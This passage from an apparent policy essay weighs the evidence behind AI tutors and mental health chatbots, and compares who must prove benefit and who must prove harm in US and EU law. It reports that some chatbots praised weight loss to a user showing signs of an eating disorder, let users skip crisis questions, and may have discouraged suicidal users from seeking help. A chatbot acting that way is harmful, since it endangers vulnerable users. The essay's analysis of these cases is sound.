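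One of the first results comes from Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor that can talk and draw. About 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's end-of-year test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate equates this with about three extra months of learning.

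Liu, who also led the Maryland trial, ran this study, and Barshay stresses that it can't prove Goblins caused the gain. The company's own marketing gives good reason to doubt that it did. Goblins advertises that two problems take about five minutes a week, or three hours over a 36-week school year. Three months of learning from three hours of practice would be extraordinary. A more likely explanation is that students who reliably did their two problems were also more diligent in the rest of their maths. The company nevertheless presents the result as an effect of using Goblins.

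Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) evaluates LitLab, which listens to young children read aloud and scores their accuracy and speed. It reports that children at nine Arkansas elementary schools whose teachers used LitLab made two to three months more progress in reading than is typical. The teachers decided whether to use the tool, so the children's own diligence matters less here, although keen teachers may get better results with any tool. Accelerate calls the result promising but wants more research, because the effect is surprisingly large for such a short period.

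Accelerate hopes to follow the Goblins study with a randomised trial. It is also working with the company Eedi on a randomised trial of Eedi's AI maths tutor. In *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate*, Eedi describes this as the tutor's first randomised trial in the United States.

Alicea and McCormick (2026) argue in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* that schools can't wait for traditional trials because AI tools change too quickly, and that researchers should first check whether a tool changes what teachers and students do. The Maryland trial partly supports them, because a few weeks of usage data from a pilot would have shown that hardly anyone was using the assistant. But trials can be quick. In its Sierra Leone trial, Google finished the lessons within nine weeks and let classes switch to a new version of Gemini partway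 through.

### What a seller could tell a school

For each product, the table gives the strongest claim the published evidence would support and the tier of the federal evidence scale it would probably meet.

| Product | What a seller could properly say | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's Guided Learning | In Sierra Leone, maths classes that used it in teacher-led lessons gained 0.26 standard deviations more in eight weeks than classes with ordinary lessons | 1 |
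| Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Students behind in maths gained 0.06 to 0.08 more in a year than students in the usual remedial sessions | 1 for the package, at most 4 for the AI tutor |
| LitLab | Young children whose teachers used it scored higher in reading than similar children in the same district | 2 |
| Goblins | Students who used it regularly scored 0.11 higher in maths than similar students who used it less | 2 according to the company, but arguably 3 |
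| The University of Maryland's assistant | One trial found lower grades in classes that had it, for reasons that remain unclear | At most 4 |

Goblins' tier is debatable because the study compares heavier users with lighter ones, which is close to the correlation the third tier describes. The Maryland assistant could still reach the fourth tier, despite the lower grades, because that tier doesn't depend on results.

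The top tier includes both Khan Academy's result, which is small but comes from American schools, and Google's Gemini result, which is larger but comes from schools unlike most American ones. For competitive federal grants, a study counts as strong evidence only if its students and setting overlap with those the grant would serve, so the Gemini trial would probably not qualify.

Products also keep their tier when they change. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, near the end of the trial, and later redesigned it to start up by itself during practice. Students' main problem was not asking for help, so the new version may well work better than the one in the trial. It could also annoy students into closing the window, and we can't tell which from the Tennessee result.

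## Whether claims of benefit and claims of harm face the same test

For any product, the burden of proof falls differently when a company sells it than when someone sues over it. Makers of most AI products on sale can say that they help without a trial like Therabot's or Khan Academy's, while a family that blames a chatbot for a death has to persuade a court. People who complain of a double standard are usually describing this general difference.

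### What sellers can show

Auditors found little evidence behind mental health apps well before ChatGPT. Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues (2019), in *Using science to sell apps*, read the app store descriptions of 73 highly ranked apps, of which 64% claimed to be effective. Only two described any evidence from people using the app, one citing a pilot study and the other users' reports of feeling better. Scientific language was much more common than such evidence. Of the 24 apps that named a specific technique, a third included at least one that the researchers could find no support for, such as listening to "binaural beats" to relieve depression.

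A second audit, Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik's *The Digital Psychiatrist* (2019), found that 3.41% of apps offering to treat anxiety or depression had research supporting their claims, and most of that research was done by people who had helped develop the app. Both audits relied on app store descriptions, so they could have missed evidence published elsewhere, though a company with a good trial would have good reason to mention it in the description.

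In 2026, Common Sense Media objected to claims such as "proven effective" that neither its own tests nor the published research supported. Its researchers posed as users as young as eight in more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps, and psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts. Common Sense Media rated Wysa's consumer app an unacceptable risk for teenagers. The app praised weight loss in a user who had described signs of an eating disorder, and it let users leave its suicide-crisis questions by choosing "You misunderstood". Two other apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the tests without notice to their users.

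Common Sense Media concludes that companies should bear the burden of proving they should be allowed to serve minors. But its evidence of harm, like much of the sellers' evidence of benefit, comes from chatbots' replies rather than users' health, so it doesn't show how many teenagers get worse. Still, a chatbot's praise for dangerous weight loss is reason enough to fix the app before anyone knows how many users have been harmed.

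In *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), EdReports, an American nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, examined what ten companies say publicly about their AI products for schools. Only one company cited third-party evidence that its AI tool improved student outcomes. Several had research on older products, and some put it on the page advertising the new AI feature, where a buyer could easily mistake it for evidence about the AI. Nearly all used some version of "trusted by teachers" without explaining how they had measured trust.

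Ten companies is a small sample, and some may hold evidence they haven't published. A vice president of SIIA, the software industry's association, said that for some companies the research "just may not be there yet" (Apfel, 2026, *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works*). That reasonably explains why a new product would lack research, but not why a company would already advertise the benefit.

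EdReports also found that most certificates and frameworks for school AI deal with privacy, safety and bias, and few examine whether students learn. Common Sense Media had rated more than 2,800 products for their learning potential, but it paused those reviews in January 2026 to concentrate on risk. Reviewers are therefore more likely to check an AI tutor for harm than for benefit, which counts against the alleged double standard.

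### What a family has to prove

In an American product liability case, the plaintiff usually has to prove that the product was defective, that such a defect can cause this kind of injury (general causation), and that it did so in this case (specific causation). The defect can be in the design, for example if a chatbot keeps a suicidal user talking instead of directing them to help, or it can be a failure to warn users of a danger.

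California law shifts part of the burden of proof from families to companies. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the state's supreme court, a claimant must first show that a product's design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A chatbot maker could therefore have to prove in court a benefit that no regulator asked it to prove.

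Statistics rarely show that a product harmed a particular person, which lawyers call specific causation. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 people would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and that using one raises the figure to 15. Among a million users there would be 150 deaths, 50 of them because of the chatbot, but nobody could tell from the figures which 50. Each family could show only a one in three chance that the chatbot was responsible. The civil standard requires more than one in two, so all 150 families could lose. Statistics alone would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

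Families therefore need evidence about the individual, such as a conversation in which the chatbot discouraged that person from seeking help. The company can answer with other evidence about them, as OpenAI did when it pointed to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

If one user in eight recovers because of a chatbot, the company can advertise that average without having to identify the users who benefited. The family faces a different test because it wants money for a particular death. A regulator that wanted to restrict the chatbot could also rely on an average, and the 50 extra deaths in the example would be a strong reason to act.

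No jury has yet decided the best-known cases. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the suit proceed and accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could test whether the chatbot caused the death. The Raine case was still at an early stage a year after the family filed it.

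### Who holds the evidence

Cen and colleagues call the companies' control over evidence the "privatization of proof". Claimants have to justify a request for records they haven't seen, and they may lack the experts and computing power to use them. The company may also have replaced the model, in which case nobody can examine the version the user interacted with.

In 24 criminal proceedings, defendants asked to see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and the courts refused in 21. A California court refused because it thought published descriptions and validation studies were enough. A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies put before it. It also knew that an audit of a similar program had found a design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Experts could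 do that audit only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered the owner to hand over the code.

Chatbot cases differ in that a family can often retrieve the conversations from the user's phone or account, as the Raines did. But the family can't learn from them how often the chatbot gives similar answers to other people, or what the company's own tests found before release.

Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A company that wants to protect its code could instead let the family's experts run the old version of the chatbot. The experts could send it the same messages a thousand times and count the dangerous replies, which would show whether the conversation was rare or typical of the design.

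Access is useful only if the company has kept records. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A rule that only forces companies to disclose the records they have may therefore encourage them to look less carefully for dangers.

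### What changes in Europe

The European Union has made it easier to prove harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death and physical injury. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

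The directive also requires a court to presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. And if the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

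The claimant therefore still bears the initial burden of proof, but withholding evidence no longer helps the company. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees the directive as part of a wider move to shift some of the burden to developers. The EU never adopted a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

Chatbot cases may still be difficult. A court can hardly decide whether suicide is "typically consistent" with a chatbot's defect when nobody knows how often such defects lead to suicide. The directive also applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it doesn't compensate someone whose chatbot simply didn't work.

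### What researchers know about harm

Evidence about harm is at least as immature as evidence about benefit. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) collected 119 papers for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and listed 22 kinds of risk and harm, from the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts to the sudden loss of a chatbot someone depends on. But the list comes from 32 papers that discuss harms without measuring them. Nobody knows how common or how severe most of the 22 are.

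Another 29 papers studied the use of chatbots for mental health support. In 18 of these, researchers wrote messages from imaginary patients and judged the replies. Much of the research on benefit relies on similar bench tests, which have the same limits. The tests can overstate harm, because a real user might ignore bad advice. They can also miss harm, because researchers usually start a new chat for each message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, which a check on single replies wouldn't detect.

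Research on "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions, is even more limited. Six of the seven papers are theoretical, and the seventh tested chatbots' replies to invented messages.

The strongest evidence of harm is about thinking and learning. Diel and colleagues found several experiments in which people who handed a mental task to a chatbot did worse afterwards, which fits the lower exam scores of the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot. Such harm is easier to prove because it is common, appears quickly, and is mild enough for researchers to assign people to the risky condition. They can't ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot they expect to make things worse.

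Loneliness falls somewhere in between. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start of the study.

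The researchers didn't randomise how long people used the chatbot, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. That is another possible explanation for the result, which people often cite as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely. A study of 3,843 adolescents that Diel and colleagues describe supports this explanation, since anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse.

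OpenAI could also misuse the same study to claim a benefit. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, so an advertiser could say that ChatGPT users became less lonely in a month. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain the change. Anyone who rejects Slingshot's uncontrolled study of Ash as proof of benefit should also reject this one as proof that chatbots reduce or increase loneliness.

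### Why a trial can show benefit and miss harm

Suppose a trial gives a chatbot to 105 people, about as many as used Therabot, and none of them has a serious event such as a suicide attempt. This is reassuring, but less than it sounds. If a fraction r of all users would have such an event, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

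(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 105 people, r is 3 / 105, or about 2.9%. The trial is therefore compatible with a chatbot that would lead to serious events in about 29,000 of a million users.

A company would need about 30,000 users without a serious event to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. Showing that a chatbot caused the events that do occur is even harder, because some people would have had them anyway. If a chatbot doubled a risk of 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, compared with about 100 in each group for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations on depression.

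A trial of ordinary size is too small for critics to prove a rare harm or for companies to prove its absence. Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters a great deal for rare harms, because that side will lose.

Companies are best placed to find out, because they have the users. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. A trial of 105 people would probably include nobody like this. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, since many people are in distress with or without a chatbot. But OpenAI could compare what happened after different versions of ChatGPT responded to such users, which nobody outside the company can do without its data.

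### The complaint from the other side

Companies can fairly complain of a double standard too. States have barred therapy by chatbot amid news reports and lawsuits about individual users, while critics ask companies for randomised trials. Nobody would accept testimonials from three grateful customers as proof that Slingshot's Ash treats depression. Diel and colleagues say the reports of harm are neither representative nor evidence of cause, but add that the number of reports has understandably drawn regulators' attention.

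Individual cases are especially hard to interpret when many people use the product and the harm is fairly common. KFF's figure of 16% implies that about 40 million American adults use chatbots for their mental health. At the usual American rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 5,600 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots made no difference, so journalists could find tragic cases every week. But if chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 5%, they would cause or prevent 280 deaths a year, and nobody would notice the change in national statistics.

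Thalidomide was different. Doctors could link it to birth defects from a small number of cases because the defects were otherwise extremely rare.

There are still good reasons to accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. A single authentic transcript can prove that a chatbot can encourage a suicidal user, while a few cases reveal very little about whether it relieves depression on average. The damage may also be irreversible, which raises H in the earlier formula.

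But a transcript mainly supports a remedy for the product that produced it. The best-known deaths involved ChatGPT and Character.AI, which people were using without clinical supervision, and Nevada's ban probably doesn't cover ChatGPT. Those deaths are a good reason to make general-purpose chatbots handle crises better, but they are much weaker evidence about an app that clinicians designed and monitor.

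### How much evidence a regulator needs

There is a similar dispute in AI policy generally, mostly about the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom, for example, vetoed a California safety bill in 2024 and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Others accept some regulation now but want strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt policies that are costly or hard to reverse.

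Casper and colleagues reply that too high a bar for evidence favours delay. Companies decide what to publish about their own failures, some harms are harder to measure than others, and the tobacco industry spent years calling for more research while people went on smoking. A government that waits for proof may also never get it, because the companies that could supply it have no reason to.

They distinguish rules about what companies may do with AI from rules about how they go about it, such as duties to assess risks, monitor products after release and report serious incidents. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing the first kind but is a reason to adopt the second, because those rules produce evidence. On this view, the state of research on therapy chatbots is a better argument for requiring companies to report suicides and other crises than for the Illinois ban.

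The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, also want policy to help generate evidence. Several of them had signed an earlier article that Casper and colleagues criticise for asking for too much proof of risk. The camps still disagree about whether governments should restrict a product while evidence is being gathered.

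Casper and colleagues describe the costs as mostly paperwork, which probably underestimates them. OpenAI could easily manage the 15 goals on their list, but a company with nine employees could not. They aim the list at developers of the most advanced systems, so it would cover ChatGPT but miss most therapy apps. Incident reports could supply some of the rates that Diel and colleagues couldn't find, but without a comparison group, they wouldn't show how many of the incidents a chatbot caused.

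### Where the double standard is real

The table shows who has to prove what in each setting.

| Setting | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of a wellness app in the US | Nobody has to prove it before sale | Whoever wants the app restricted must make the case |
| FDA authorisation | The company must prove it | The company must show that the risks are acceptable |
| American advertising law | The seller must hold evidence, but a regulator that sues must prove the evidence inadequate | The same rule applies to claims that a product is safe |
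| Injury suit in the US | In some California design cases, the company must prove it once the family has proved causation | The family must prove it |
| Injury suit in the EU under the new directive | A useless product gives no right to compensation | The family must prove it, with help from disclosure and presumptions |
| School purchase | Usually nobody has to prove it | The company often has to pass privacy and safety checks |
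| State ban on AI therapy | Proof usually makes no difference | The state doesn't have to prove it |

The alleged asymmetry is clearest for wellness apps and general-purpose chatbots in the United States. Companies can sell these products without proving any benefit, while people injured by these products must prove a defect and the harm it caused, using evidence that the companies largely control. The asymmetry disappears when a company seeks FDA authorisation, and the state bans reverse it to the company's disadvantage.

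For claims of both benefit and harm, the burden of proof depends largely on who is asking for a change. The campaign group that sued the homeopathy company in California had to prove that the remedies didn't work, just as the Raines have to prove that ChatGPT caused a death. A company that wants the FDA's permission has to prove both benefit and safety. The rule that claimants must prove their case would remain in place after any reform of AI law.

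Applying different tests to claims of benefit and claims of harm doesn't justify letting one side keep the evidence to itself. A chatbot company can search its users' data for benefits and publish the good results, while a family that wants to search the same data for harm must first persuade a judge. Europe's directive addresses part of this problem, as American judges could by ordering more disclosure. In schools, the more neglected question is whether students learn anything, and a district can ask the seller for evidence of learning without going to court.
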